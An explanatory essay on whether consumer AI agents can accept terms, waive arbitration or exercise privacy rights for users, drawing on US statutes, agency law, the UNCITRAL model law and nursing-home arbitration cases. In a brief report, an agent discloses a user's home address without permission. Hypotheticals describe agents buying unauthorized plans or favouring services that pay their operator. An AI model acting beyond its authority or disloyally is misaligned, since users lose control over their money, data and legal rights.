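# Can an AI agent exercise or waive legal rights for the person it serves?

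## What it means for software to exercise or give up a right

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as clicking, buying or writing to a company, to reach a goal a person has set. Many of these actions have legal effect when a human performs them. Clicking "I agree" can form a contract, ticking a box can let a company track someone's browsing, and submitting a short form can end a subscription or stop the sale of personal data. Now that consumers delegate these tasks to software, courts and regulators have to decide whether the software's click counts as the consumer's own, and developers have to decide what the software should click when the consumer has given no instruction.

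The *user* is the person the AI agent serves. The *operating company* is the firm that runs the agent and offers it to the user, as Meta does with its agent, Muse. The *business* is the company that receives the acceptance, cancellation or objection, for instance a shop, a bank or a streaming service. The operating company often relies on other firms. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of thirty experts in Valencia, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) observe that a single task may run through an underlying model, a layer of software that directs it, outside tools and further services, all maintained by different parties. That makes it hard to say afterwards who controlled a given decision, and the user has usually signed up with only one of those firms.

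### What consumer agents do in late 2026

Unlike a chatbot, which can help word an email, an agent can in principle receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it, as Ortutay (2026) explains in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*. Meta released Muse in the United States in September 2026, and Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes an agent that opens a browser, fills out forms, negotiates for the user and keeps working after the user closes the app. According to NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026), more than 10 million people in the US and Canada created a Muse agent in its first month and a half. A retired man in Houston saved about $500 a year by having Muse cancel one subscription and negotiate another down, which it can do by telephone. OpenAI's competing agents, called Dots, reached ordinary paying subscribers worldwide, including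 in Europe, on December 2. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a price cut on a television the user has just bought, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Smaller firms sell similar products. A San Francisco woman in CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* uses one to return online purchases, and got $250 back. According to PYMNTS's *Consumer AI Agents Put the Subscription Economy on Notice* (2026), a user needs only one word to have an agent deal with a forgotten subscription.

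These products stop for the user's approval before some actions. Muse checks with the user before "sensitive actions", and Meta gives sending an email and making a purchase as examples. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase an agent makes through its payment service. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects that users will later approve whole classes of purchase in advance by setting a spending limit, a category or a period.

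Checkpoints of this kind protect money. Accepting all cookies on a website or agreeing to a clause that bars the user from court costs no money and sends no email, so it is far from clear that either would trigger a request for approval. The checks also don't always work. One Muse user told NPR that his agent had given his home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace without permission.

### Two meanings of "agent"

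In software, "agent" describes what a program does. *Delegation Rights*, a 2026 paper on agents and online platforms, contrasts AI agents with older tools such as browser extensions. An extension may change how a page looks, but the person still decides on each transaction and carries it out. An AI agent can work inside the user's account, where, according to the paper, it may become the "channel through which the user's account rights are exercised".

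In law, an agent is one party to a relationship between persons. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes the standard US definition, in which one person, the *principal*, shows agreement that another person shall act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control, and that other person agrees to do so. The relationship is *fiduciary*, meaning the agent must act for the principal's benefit and not for anyone else's. For example, a lawyer who settles a case for a client is an agent. Courts have also developed rules on how far an agent's power extends and what protection outsiders get when they deal with one.

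An AI agent does not meet the definition of a *legal agent*, even when it does the same work as a human one, because it is not a person, cannot agree to the relationship in any way the law recognises, and cannot be sued for disloyalty. The company that operates it is a person in law and can take on duties of loyalty. Whether the company has done so depends on what it has promised and how it behaves.

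American statutes use the word "agent" in two further senses. In laws on electronic transactions, an *electronic agent* is a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. In state privacy laws, an *authorized agent* is someone a consumer has appointed to file privacy requests. A program can be an electronic agent without owing anyone loyalty, and being one does not by itself determine whether it may file a privacy request.

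### Exercising a right and giving one up

To exercise a right is to use a power that a statute or contract already provides. A consumer does so by opting out of the sale of personal data, cancelling a subscription, objecting to a use of data or refusing consent. To *waive* a right is to give it up. In *Johnson v. Zerbst* (1938), a case about a criminal defendant's right to a lawyer, the US Supreme Court gave its best-known definition of waiver: "an intentional relinquishment or abandonment of a known right or privilege". A much lower standard applies to consumer contracts. Someone who accepts terms after fair notice usually cannot escape a clause by showing that they never read it.

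The most common waiver online is the *arbitration clause*, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator and gives up the right to go to court. It often bars class actions too, so customers with small losses cannot pool their claims. Most customers learn of the clause only after something has gone wrong, if at all. The consequences can be considerable even when the person who clicked was poorly placed to weigh them. The law firm Proskauer reports a 2020 decision in which players of the video game Fortnite sued as a group after hackers breached their accounts. A federal court in North Carolina sent the claims to individual arbitration, even though a minor had accepted the terms. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* treats the user's liability for an agent's transactions as an open question.

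Consent to the use of personal data is a weaker kind of waiver that gives a company permission it would otherwise lack. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, people can withdraw consent at any time, but withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful. An arbitration clause is harder to get out of because the customer normally needs the company's agreement to drop it.

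Exercising a right can also do harm. A user who cancels a subscription may lose a price that the company no longer offers to new customers, and a user who refuses cookies may lose saved settings. A mistaken opt-out is usually easy to reverse, but a mistaken cancellation may not be.

### When silence means no, and when it means yes

Most choices an AI agent meets online are either *opt-in*, where the company may not go ahead until the person says yes, or *opt-out*, where it may go ahead until the person objects. Silence therefore means no under opt-in and yes under opt-out.

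European and American law often take opposite approaches to the same practice. Consent under the GDPR is opt-in and requires a clear, active step. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held in a case against the online gaming company Planet49 that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent to tracking cookies. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) is mostly opt-out. A business covered by the Act may sell a consumer's personal information until the consumer tells it to stop, but it needs permission first if it knows the consumer is under 16. Some browsers can send this opt-out to every site automatically through a signal called the Global Privacy Control.

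Contracts also mix opt-in and opt-out designs. Signing up for a subscription is opt-in because the customer must act to enter it. Renewal and arbitration are commonly opt-out. The subscription renews unless the customer cancels, and the arbitration clause stands unless the customer refuses it by a deadline.

An agent designed to leave every legal choice alone is not necessarily neutral, because the law or the contract determines the effect of doing nothing. Ignoring a European cookie banner protects the user, since no answer means no consent. In California, however, a business can continue selling the user's data if the agent does nothing.

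### Ana's free trial

Ana tells her AI agent to start a free trial of a streaming service and to cancel it before it costs anything. She gives no other instruction. The site shows a cookie banner and a "Sign up" button with a link to the terms, which contain an arbitration clause that customers can refuse in writing within 30 days. After the trial, the subscription renews at $14.99 a month. The service also sells customers' data by default, so it will sell Ana's unless she objects.

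One errand, which Ana might describe as a single task, involves at least seven separate legal acts:

| Legal act | Kind of act | What silence means on the site's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the cookie banner | Accepting permits data use; refusing exercises a right | Depends on the banner and on where Ana lives |
| Clicking "Sign up" | Entering a contract | No trial |
| Accepting the arbitration clause, by the same click | Giving up the right to go to court | No trial, so no clause |
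| Agreeing to renewal at $14.99 a month | Permitting future charges | No trial |
| Refusing arbitration in writing | Exercising a right under the contract | The clause stands after 30 days |
| Objecting to the sale of data | Exercising a right | The sale goes on |
| Cancelling before the trial ends | Exercising a right | Ana pays |

Ana explicitly asked for the sign-up and the cancellation. The arbitration clause comes with the sign-up, so the agent cannot do what she asked without at least clicking the button that the service treats as acceptance. Agreement to the renewal price also comes with the sign-up, but it is a separate act, because the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a US federal statute of 2010, requires a seller to obtain the consumer's express informed consent before charging for a plan that renews unless cancelled. A purchase checkpoint might miss this agreement, since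 nothing is charged on the day.

Ana has given no instruction about cookies, the sale of her data or the written refusal of arbitration. The refusal is easy to miss because, if the trial lasts a week, the agent finishes its errand with more than three weeks left in the refusal period and no other reason to return to the site. Cancelling would stop the charges, but it would not by itself refuse the arbitration clause or end the sale of data the service has already collected.

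### Legal effect and good conduct

Each act in the table raises two questions. The first is whether it has legal effect, so that Ana and the streaming service can each rely on it. The second is whether the agent should do it. The answers can differ. If the agent accepts arbitration when Ana would have refused, the acceptance might still bind her. If it objects to the sale of her data, as she would have wished, the service might reject the objection because a machine sent it. Legal effect mainly concerns Ana and the business, whereas Ana would complain to the operating company if the agent chose badly.

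Disputes over legal effect have so far tended to involve software on the business's side. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information its website chatbot gave a passenger about fares. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which a customer's AI agent gives a consent or enters a transaction that the customer later disowns. Identity checks do not settle such disputes, because they verify the customer but not the agent or its instructions. Some businesses have tried to assign responsibility by contract. According to NPR, Wells Fargo's updated terms make customers who give an AI agent their login details solely responsible for whatever it does. The bank also reserves the right to block such tools. Others limit agents' access. Steele notes that Amazon moved to block Muse from shopping on its site and that United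 Airlines has restricted agents on its digital services.

Where no such term decides the matter, there are three main views of whose act the click is. The first is that any click by the software is the user's own act. *Anumati* (2026), a paper on consent between AI agents, reads the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act this way, so that the contract binds the user even if the user never knew of it. The second is that the click binds the user only as far as the user authorized it. This fits the account in *Delegation Rights*, in which an agent's authority comes from the account holder's permission and extends no further. The third is that some choices, especially consent to data use, require a decision by the person concerned, which software cannot make for them however broad its instructions.

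## The view that whatever the software clicks is the user's own act

A person who signs a contract with a pen is bound by it, and this view treats an AI agent as the same kind of tool. Ana started the agent, told it what she wanted and stood to gain from the free trial, so the law should treat its click on "Sign up" as hers and hold her to the attached terms, whether or not she knew of them.

The most practical reason for this view is that it protects the business. When the streaming service receives a sign-up in Ana's name, it usually cannot tell whether she or her software submitted it, and it cannot see what she told the software to do. If she could undo the contract by pointing to those private instructions, the service would bear a risk it could not check.

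Ana also chose to use an agent to save the few minutes it would have taken to sign up herself. If the agent's mistakes fell on the service, the service would bear the loss from a decision it had no part in. Users who could disown their software's clicks could also keep the purchases that turned out well and cancel the rest. Businesses might then refuse to deal with agents, which would hurt the people who find them useful.

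These reasons are weaker in some cases. Amazon and United Airlines restrict agents on their sites, so some businesses can evidently detect at least some of them. Ana chose her agent, but the operating company designed it, updates it and profits from it. A rule that protects the streaming service therefore doesn't settle whether Ana or the operating company should ultimately bear the loss.

### The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

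American law adopted much of the tool view before AI agents existed. The main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999)* (UETA), a model statute by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws that has force only where a legislature enacts it. Every state except New York has enacted it, according to Proskauer. Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, for instance, repeats the model's rule on contracts between machines word for word.

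The Commissioners wanted only to stop courts from rejecting a contract merely because it was electronic, and they left the rest of contract law alone. The Act applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer that agreement from conduct. Ana would almost certainly meet this condition by sending software to a website.

Ana's agent is an *electronic agent* under section 2 whenever it works unsupervised, because the definition covers any automated means that someone uses "independently to initiate an action" or to respond to electronic records. In their official comments, the Commissioners describe such a program as a tool and add that "the employer of a tool is responsible for the results obtained" from it, because a tool has no will of its own.

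Section 9 deals with *attribution*, which means deciding whose act a record or signature is. It belongs to a person "if it was the act of the person", and any kind of evidence can prove this, including a login or a PIN. According to the comments, a person's acts include those of the person's electronic agent. The Commissioners give three examples of a purchase order that counts as the buyer's own:

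- The buyer types their name in an email.
- The buyer's employee, who has authority to do so, types the buyer's name.
- The buyer's computer, programmed to reorder stock, sends the order by itself.

The rule attributes a machine's signature to "the person operating or programing the machine" rather than to the machine itself. In the usual example, one business both operates and programs the machine. Ana operates her agent, but a company programmed it, and the comment gives no way to choose between her and the company.

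Under Section 14, which covers automated transactions, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms that resulted. An individual can also form a contract with an electronic agent, for example by buying a book from an online shop. Ordinary contract law determines the terms. The Commissioners anticipated the objection that a machine cannot intend to make a contract, and replied that the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine".

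*Anumati* relies on section 14 when it treats the contract as binding on a user who never knew of it. The text does not go quite that far, because it removes only the objection that no human looked at the transaction. The service must still show under section 9 that the act was Ana's, and even then the act's effect depends on the context and on other law. The best support for the broader reading is the introductory note, where the Commissioners wrote that the actions of such machines "will bind the user of the machine" whether or not a human reviewed them. But that note is commentary, and the employee in the second example has authority to place the order. Whether software needs similar authority is the main disagreement between this view and the view that the user is bound only by what was authorized.

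### The condition in federal law

Congress passed its own statute, the E-SIGN Act (*Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* in the U.S. Code), in 2000. A state can replace E-SIGN's general rules by enacting UETA in its standard form, or by adopting other procedures that are consistent with E-SIGN and do not favour a particular technology. E-SIGN therefore matters most where a state has not enacted UETA, as in New York.

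Under 15 U.S.C. 7001(h), a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The definitions in the U.S. Code do not include "attributable", so a court has to look elsewhere, usually to state law.

This condition is a problem for the view that every click by the software is automatically the user's. If that view were right, Congress would have had little reason to add the condition. A defender of the tool view can reply that it excludes cases in which the software was never the user's tool, such as when a thief runs a program through Ana's account. The wording fits both readings.

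Another part of E-SIGN depends on what the consumer can personally do. When another law requires a business to give a consumer information in writing, an electronic copy is enough only if the consumer has agreed to receive one. She must give or confirm that agreement electronically, in a way that "reasonably demonstrates" that she can open the information. If Ana's agent clicks the box, the click arguably demonstrates only that the agent can open the information. Failing this test does not by itself invalidate the contract.

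### When the agent makes a mistake

Suppose Ana's agent buys an annual plan instead of starting the free trial. Section 10 of UETA provides three ways to handle errors in records that pass between the parties.

The first applies when the parties have agreed on a security procedure for catching errors. If only one side followed the procedure, that side can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. Large trading partners make such agreements, but consumers and streaming services rarely do.

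The second protects individuals, but only when they make an error themselves "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". The rule applies only if the other side's program gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must also report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from it. If Ana orders ten tickets instead of one on a site with no confirmation page, she can use this rule.

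If her agent orders the ten tickets, she cannot use this route, because the Commissioners explain that it is limited to human error and that a mistake by an electronic agent is a "system error". Ana therefore has less protection when she delegates the purchase than when she makes it herself, although she may understand the software no better than the shop's website. The confirmation page, which the Commissioners recommend as a safeguard, also helps her less, because the agent that made the mistake may click "Confirm".

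That leaves the third route, the general law of mistake together with the parties' contract. In broad terms, a person who made a mistake the other side did not share can avoid a contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake and the mistaken person did not bear the risk of it. A service that sells annual plans every day has no reason to suspect one more order, but it would have reason to suspect an order for 400 annual plans from one household. Even then, the service could argue that Ana accepted the risk by using the tool.

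Section 10 does protect against harsh terms in one respect, because the parties cannot agree to exclude the rule on individual errors or the law of mistake. If a business's terms make customers solely responsible for their agents, those terms may therefore not settle every case, although a court would take the contract into account.

### The United Nations model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The General Assembly recommended it to all states that December, reasoning that uncertainty about the legal effect of automation could hold back digital trade. Unlike UETA, the model law expressly covers systems that do not always produce the same output from the same input.

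Article 7 attributes the system's act according to any procedure the parties have agreed on, and otherwise to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". Nobody can escape attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.

UNCITRAL (2025) explains in its guide to the text that the aim is to find the person with the strongest link to the act. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited. The person need not have known what the system was doing. For Ana's sign-up, most of these factors point to her, but control points partly to the operating company. UNCITRAL had such arrangements in mind, and the text preserves both the law of agency and any claim a user may have against the system's supplier.

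Article 8, which states may leave out, limits the effect of attribution. The other party cannot rely on an automated act if two conditions hold:

- The party using the system could not reasonably have expected the act.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

This covers systems that work as designed as well as faulty ones. It would help Ana with the 400 plans, but probably not with the single annual plan, since nothing about that order would alert the service. UNCITRAL made the article optional after concluding that a special rule was unnecessary and might interfere with national contract law, but it accepted that some jurisdictions might find one useful.

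No state appears to have adopted the model law. The status table that UNCITRAL (2026) issued on September 1, 2026 lists enactments of its model laws up to the one from 2022 and does not include this one. Legislation in 88 states follows or draws on UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes an effort to help Commonwealth countries adopt the newer texts, including the one on automated contracting. For now, the model law on automated contracting shows what international drafters could agree on, but no consumer can rely on it in court.

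### Programs that follow fixed rules

The Commissioners wrote UETA assuming that an electronic agent could act only within its preset programming. But in one comment they raised the possibility of programs able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically", and suggested that courts could interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly. The statute's age is therefore a poor reason to think it excludes AI agents.

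It is a better reason to question the Commissioners' account of intention. A shopkeeper who programs a computer to order more stock when 20 items remain has already decided to buy, and the computer carries out that decision. An AI agent receives a goal and works out the steps itself. Ana decided on a free trial, but nobody decided that she would accept arbitration. UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule on how to determine a person's state of mind when an automated system acts for them, but dropped it and left the matter to judges.

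Defenders of the tool view can fairly reply that most people who click the sign-up button themselves never decide anything about arbitration either, yet the clause usually binds them after fair notice. But that reply works only if clicking the button was part of the task Ana gave the agent. It would not justify binding her to a paid sports channel that the agent added because it seemed like good value. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Challenging Electronic Assent*, an electronic act counts as assent under UETA only if someone performs it with intent to agree. A court would have to find that intent in what Ana asked for, or else treat her use of the agent as enough.

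### Exercising rights under these statutes

These texts mainly concern making and performing contracts. They support some of the acts by which a user exercises a right, but not all.

UETA applies to transactions between two or more people, and its comments exclude acts that a person performs alone, such as making a will. But a notice that one party sends under an existing contract is part of the transaction, so the Act should cover both Ana's cancellation and her written refusal of arbitration. Under another comment, such a notice can be effective without a signature if it is attributable to the sender. The notice must reach a system that the recipient has designated or uses for messages of that kind. If the terms name an email address for refusing arbitration, Ana's agent should write to that address and not to a customer-service chat.

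The model law is clearer on this point. It covers ending a contract and, according to UNCITRAL's guide, exercising rights under that contract. A business could not reject Ana's cancellation solely because no human had reviewed it, though it might have other grounds for doing so.

Her objection to the sale of her data is harder to classify. The right to object comes from a privacy statute and exists even for visitors who have no contract with the site. E-SIGN does not change rights and duties under other statutes, except requirements for paper or ink. Legislation on the automated processing of personal data overrides the model law. Whether her objection counts, and whether an agent can accept cookies for her, therefore depends mostly on privacy law.

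The tool view should apply whether the agent accepts terms or exercises a right. If the agent's click on "I agree" is the user's act, so is its click on "Do not sell my personal information". A business that relied on the first click but rejected the second because software made it would have to explain the difference.

### Recent attempts to update the rules

New legislation has so far tended to repeat the older approach. In *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026*, the Parliament of Mauritius replaced the term "electronic agent" with "automated message system". A court may not reject a contract solely because no human reviewed what such a system did. The error rule again helps only a human who makes an input error while dealing with another party's system, and the amendments add no rules on attribution or unexpected acts. The President signed the Act in May 2026, but it takes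 effect only when the government proclaims a date.

The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and scholars that drafts model legislation, has worked on the problem from the consumer's side. In January 2023 it helped UNCITRAL's secretariat hold a discussion with people who design, operate and use automated systems. UNCITRAL's next draft contained new principles on state of mind and liability.

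The Institute's own project concerns digital assistants that consumers use to make contracts. It also starts by treating the assistant's acts as the consumer's, but it adds protections that UETA lacks, such as disclosure of the assistant's conflicts of interest and safeguards against businesses that try to manipulate the assistant. Consumer law continues to apply as if the consumer had acted personally. In Ana's case, the sign-up would bind her, but if she lived in the EU she would normally still have the right to withdraw from an online contract within 14 days.

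## The view that the user is bound only by what was authorized

Suppose Ana had asked a friend to start the free trial, and the friend had bought an annual plan instead. Few people would say that Ana had bought it. A court would look at what she told the friend to do, what she had led the streaming service to believe, and whether she accepted the purchase once she knew about it. The second view applies the same tests to her AI agent.

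The main argument for this view is that an AI agent works out its own steps towards a goal, so it resembles a human assistant more than a tool. Courts have long experience deciding who bears the loss when someone with that much discretion makes a mistake. Their rules protect outsiders who rely on appearances and spare people from transactions they neither authorized nor appeared to authorize.

The rules also distinguish between acts that the tool view treats alike. Under the tool view, every click is Ana's, so she is bound to a sports channel nobody mentioned just as she is bound to the trial she wanted. A limit such as "spend nothing" might guide the software, but it would never protect her against the business. E-SIGN also leaves room for the authorization view, because it requires that the software's action be legally attributable to the person bound. Courts must decide that under state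 law, and agency law is an obvious place to look.

### What "start a free trial" covers

The standard reference in the United States is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law that judges often follow although it is not a statute. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has *actual authority* when it "reasonably believes", from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act as it does. Lawyers would hesitate to say that software believes anything, so a court applying this test to an AI agent would probably ask what a sensible human assistant would have understood from the same words.

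Ana expressly authorized her agent to start the trial and to cancel it in time. The agent's other authority is implied. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, implied authority can come from custom and from whatever is reasonably incidental to the express instruction.

Whether that includes giving up a jury trial is open to argument. The service would argue that the agent could not start the free trial without clicking "Sign up", and that anyone who asks an assistant to sign them up for something expects it to accept the usual terms. Ana would reply that she asked for something free and short, while the clause could outlast the free trial by years. In 2024 Disney argued that a man who had once started a free trial of Disney+ had to arbitrate a claim over his wife's death after a meal at a restaurant in its Florida resort. It dropped the argument after public criticism.

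On the click itself, the service has the better argument, because Ana must have expected to accept some terms and there was no other way to get the trial. Her position improves if the clause is unusual, and it is strong wherever the agent had an alternative. Starting a trial does not require accepting all cookies if the banner also has a "Reject" button. Applied to the whole errand, the test gives a range of answers:

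| What the agent does | Did Ana's instruction cover it? |
|---|---|
| Clicks "Sign up", which accepts the arbitration clause | Probably, since there is no other way to start the trial |
| Agrees to renewal at $14.99 a month | Probably, but only as a step towards a trial that it then cancels |
| Cancels before the trial ends | Yes, expressly |
| Accepts all cookies | No, if it could have refused them |
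| Refuses arbitration in writing | Doubtful, because the trial does not depend on it |
| Objects to the sale of her data | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Buys the annual plan | No |

The two doubtful acts would both protect Ana. An agent that strictly follows its instructions will accept the arbitration clause and never send the refusal, unless she has given it a more general instruction, such as "never give up my right to sue if you can avoid it".

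### What the service could reasonably believe

An act outside Ana's instruction can still bind her through *apparent authority*, which exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone has power to act for her and that belief is traceable to what she said or did. Her agent cannot create it by claiming to have her permission. Ana might create it by giving the agent her login and card, or by paying without complaint for its earlier purchases from the same shop.

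Agency law answers most of the objection that a business cannot see a user's private instructions, because it has never required the business to see them. If a restaurant owner privately forbids the manager to order more than $500 of wine at a time, a wine merchant who doesn't know about the limit can usually enforce an ordinary $800 order. Under a similar rule in the Restatement, when the outsider does not know that the principal exists, private instructions cannot reduce the agent's authority below what the outsider would reasonably have assumed. The business bears the risk only if a reasonable business would have questioned the order, or if the user did nothing to suggest that the agent acted for her.

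The case is harder when the agent logs in as Ana, because the service then thinks it is dealing with Ana herself and forms no belief about anyone's authority. A court could apply *estoppel*, which makes a person who carelessly lets others believe that a transaction is hers liable to anyone who justifiably relied on that belief and suffered a loss as a result. A shop that has shipped a television would meet this test more easily than a service that has provided a week of free films. The sums at stake are no longer trivial. Purchases through Muse averaged over $200, according to Meta figures reported in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026).

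Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. If Ana tells her agent to stop, its actual authority ends once it has notice, but a shop can keep relying on its apparent authority until the shop has reason to doubt it. She would be wise to withdraw the agent's access to her accounts as well.

### Approving the act afterwards

*Ratification* means approving an unauthorized act afterward, which makes the act as binding as if the user had authorized it from the start. Ana can ratify in words or by conduct, for example by watching the sports channel for a month after seeing it on her bill. Ratification covers the whole transaction, so if she keeps the annual plan, she also accepts its arbitration clause.

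Ana must also know the important facts. She could argue that she kept the plan without knowing about the clause. That argument is weaker if the service emailed her the terms, since a court may decide that she took the risk of not reading them.

Ratification can also validate an act that protects the user. If the agent refuses arbitration in writing without being asked, Ana can remove the doubt about its authority by approving the refusal later. She would need to do so before the 30 days run out, because a late approval generally cannot take away a right the other side gained when the deadline passed. She can do that only if the agent promptly tells her what it has sent.

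### The requirement that an agent be a person

Since only a person can be a legal agent, the Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Read literally, this implies the tool view. *AI Agents are not ready* adds the practical objection that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an AI agent does, so the relationship does not fit the simple pair of principal and agent. It also argues that the software cannot meet an agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience, and that the threat of a lawsuit does not deter it.

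One way around the problem is to treat the company operating the software as the legal agent and the software as its tool, like a travel agency's booking system. The company's terms might deny that it is the user's agent, but courts look at what the parties do as well as the label they choose.

This route would impose a demanding duty of loyalty. Under the Restatement, an agent must not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the work, act for the other side of the transaction, or use the principal's confidential information for its own purposes. Taking a commission from the streaming service would breach the first duty, and using Ana's instructions to sell advertising could breach the third. She could consent, but only after the company had disclosed the facts that would reasonably affect her judgment, and only to a specific act or a type of transaction that she could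 expect. A vague sentence in the company's terms would probably not be enough.

The company would also be responsible for any other firm it appointed as a subagent to do part of the work, which would help with the chain of firms that Jenkins and colleagues describe. The streaming service would benefit too, because a person who claims to act for someone else ordinarily guarantees that they have the power to do so. If Ana were not bound by the annual plan because it was unauthorized, the service might recover its loss from the operating company.

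The other way is to apply the rules by analogy. A court would ask whether Ana's instruction covered the click and what the service could reasonably believe, without deciding that the software is legally an agent. This is simpler and is enough to settle a dispute between Ana and the service, but no one would owe her a duty of loyalty. If the agent favoured a service that paid its operating company, she would have to rely on the company's promises or on consumer law.

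Loyalty could still be a design requirement. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that negotiate for people, turns five duties from agency law into events a program can look for in a log. An agent fails on loyalty if it binds the user to terms worse than the user's limit, and on authority if it takes a binding step beyond its permission without asking first. The loyalty test is narrower than the legal duty. An agent that accepted the worst deal within the limit would pass, although a human agent who did the same for no good reason could be in breach. The benchmark records the quality of the deal separately.

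### Relatives who signed nursing-home papers

The closest precedents involve a *power of attorney*, a signed document that lets one person handle legal matters for another. In *Kindred Nursing Centers v. Clark* (2017), Joe Wellner's wife and Olive Clark's daughter each held one when their relatives moved into a Kentucky nursing home. Each signed admission papers that included an agreement to arbitrate disputes. After both residents died, their families sued over the care, and the home demanded arbitration.

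The Kentucky Supreme Court refused to let anyone sign away another person's right to a jury trial under a power of attorney that did not specifically mention that right. Amundsen Davis' *U.S. Supreme Court Rebuffs Challenge to Nursing Home Arbitration Agreements* explains that the court based this on the state constitution, which calls the right "sacred" and "inviolate".

The US Supreme Court rejected this rule by seven votes to one. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, courts must treat arbitration agreements like other contracts, and the Court held that the Kentucky rule singled them out for "disfavored treatment" (SCOTUSblog, *Kindred Nursing Centers Limited Partnership v. Clark*, 2017). The Kentucky judges had presented the rule as one about fundamental rights in general, but the Supreme Court found this unconvincing, according to the National Consumer Law Center. The state constitution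 also protects the right to sell property, yet no one had argued that a power of attorney must mention furniture before a relative can sell it. The other contracts the rule would cover were fanciful, such as consent to an arranged marriage.

The families also argued that the Act governs only how courts enforce contracts and leaves states free to decide how people make them. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, answered that this reading would let a state declare everyone incompetent to sign an arbitration agreement.

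But the courts still had to decide what each document covered. Olive Clark's daughter could "dispose of all matters affecting me and/or my estate in any possible way", which was broad enough to cover the arbitration agreement, and that family lost. Courthouse News reports that the Court did not reverse the Wellner judgment, because the Kentucky judges might have read Wellner's document narrowly for reasons unconnected with the invalid rule. In November 2017 they confirmed that they had. Lexis Legal News (2017) reports that his wife therefore had no authority to sign and the home could not enforce the agreement. She could make contracts concerning property, but the majority did not think an advance agreement to arbitrate injury claims was such a contract.

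Another Kentucky case reached the opposite result on similar wording. In *Kindred Nursing Centers Limited Partnership v. Powell* (2019), the Kentucky Court of Appeals held that Terrell Powell could agree to arbitration for a woman named Virginia, who had given him power to make contracts, to rent out or sell land and belongings, and to bring or defend lawsuits. Only the wrongful death claim stayed in court (Lexis Legal News, 2019). Judges disagreed over two formal documents that most people would take to mean the same thing, and Ana's one-sentence instruction leaves much more room for disagreement.

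A third case involved no document. Georgia McGinty was hurt when the Uber carrying her crashed. When Uber invoked its arbitration clause, she said that her 12-year-old daughter had accepted the updated terms while ordering food on her phone. New Jersey's Appellate Division held in *McGinty v. Zheng* (2024) that the clause was enforceable whether the mother or the daughter had clicked. Ana's agent is in a similar position because it works inside an account she has opened to it. The decision comes from a state appeals court and doesn't concern a software agent, but it suggests that judges may have little sympathy for a user who hands over a logged-in account and later disowns a routine click.

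### Why a special rule for arbitration would probably fail

After *Kindred*, a state law requiring an AI agent to get the user's express permission before accepting an arbitration clause would probably fail for consumer contracts under the Federal Arbitration Act if it covered only arbitration. Extending the law to a few other commitments that agents are unlikely to make would not change that. Courts would also scrutinize a rule of interpretation with the same effect. On remand, in *Kindred Nursing Centers Limited Partnership v. Wellner* (2017), the Kentucky Supreme Court repeated its earlier statement that authority to give up a jury trial "is not to be inferred lightly". That caution is hard to reconcile with *Kindred* unless judges apply it to other serious commitments too.

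A general rule has a much better chance. A state could provide that an AI agent's routine instructions do not cover any term an ordinary user would find surprising, whether it concerns arbitration, automatic price rises or a penalty for leaving early. The state would have to apply the rule equally to all such terms.

*Kindred* limits state law, not private choices. An operating company can design its agent to stop at every arbitration clause, and Ana can tell hers never to accept one. A court can treat her instruction like any other limit on the agent's authority, though the service may still win on apparent authority if it had no way of knowing about the instruction.

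### Mandates and identity wallets in Europe

Lawyers in continental Europe use the *mandate*, a contract by which one person entrusts another with legal acts. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, describes an AI agent as a technical means of expressing someone's will, but argues that its click binds the user only within the powers the user gave it. An act beyond those powers generally has no effect against the user, unless the other side could rely on apparent authority. The user can then seek recourse from the tool's supplier under their contract. If there is damage, EU product liability law, which now expressly covers software, may also help.

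Some national codes contain the kind of rule that *Kindred* forbids. Under article 1989 of the French Civil Code, an agent's power to settle a dispute does not include the power to submit it to arbitration. A French consumer would rarely need this protection, because the code also prevents businesses from enforcing arbitration clauses against people who did not contract as professionals.

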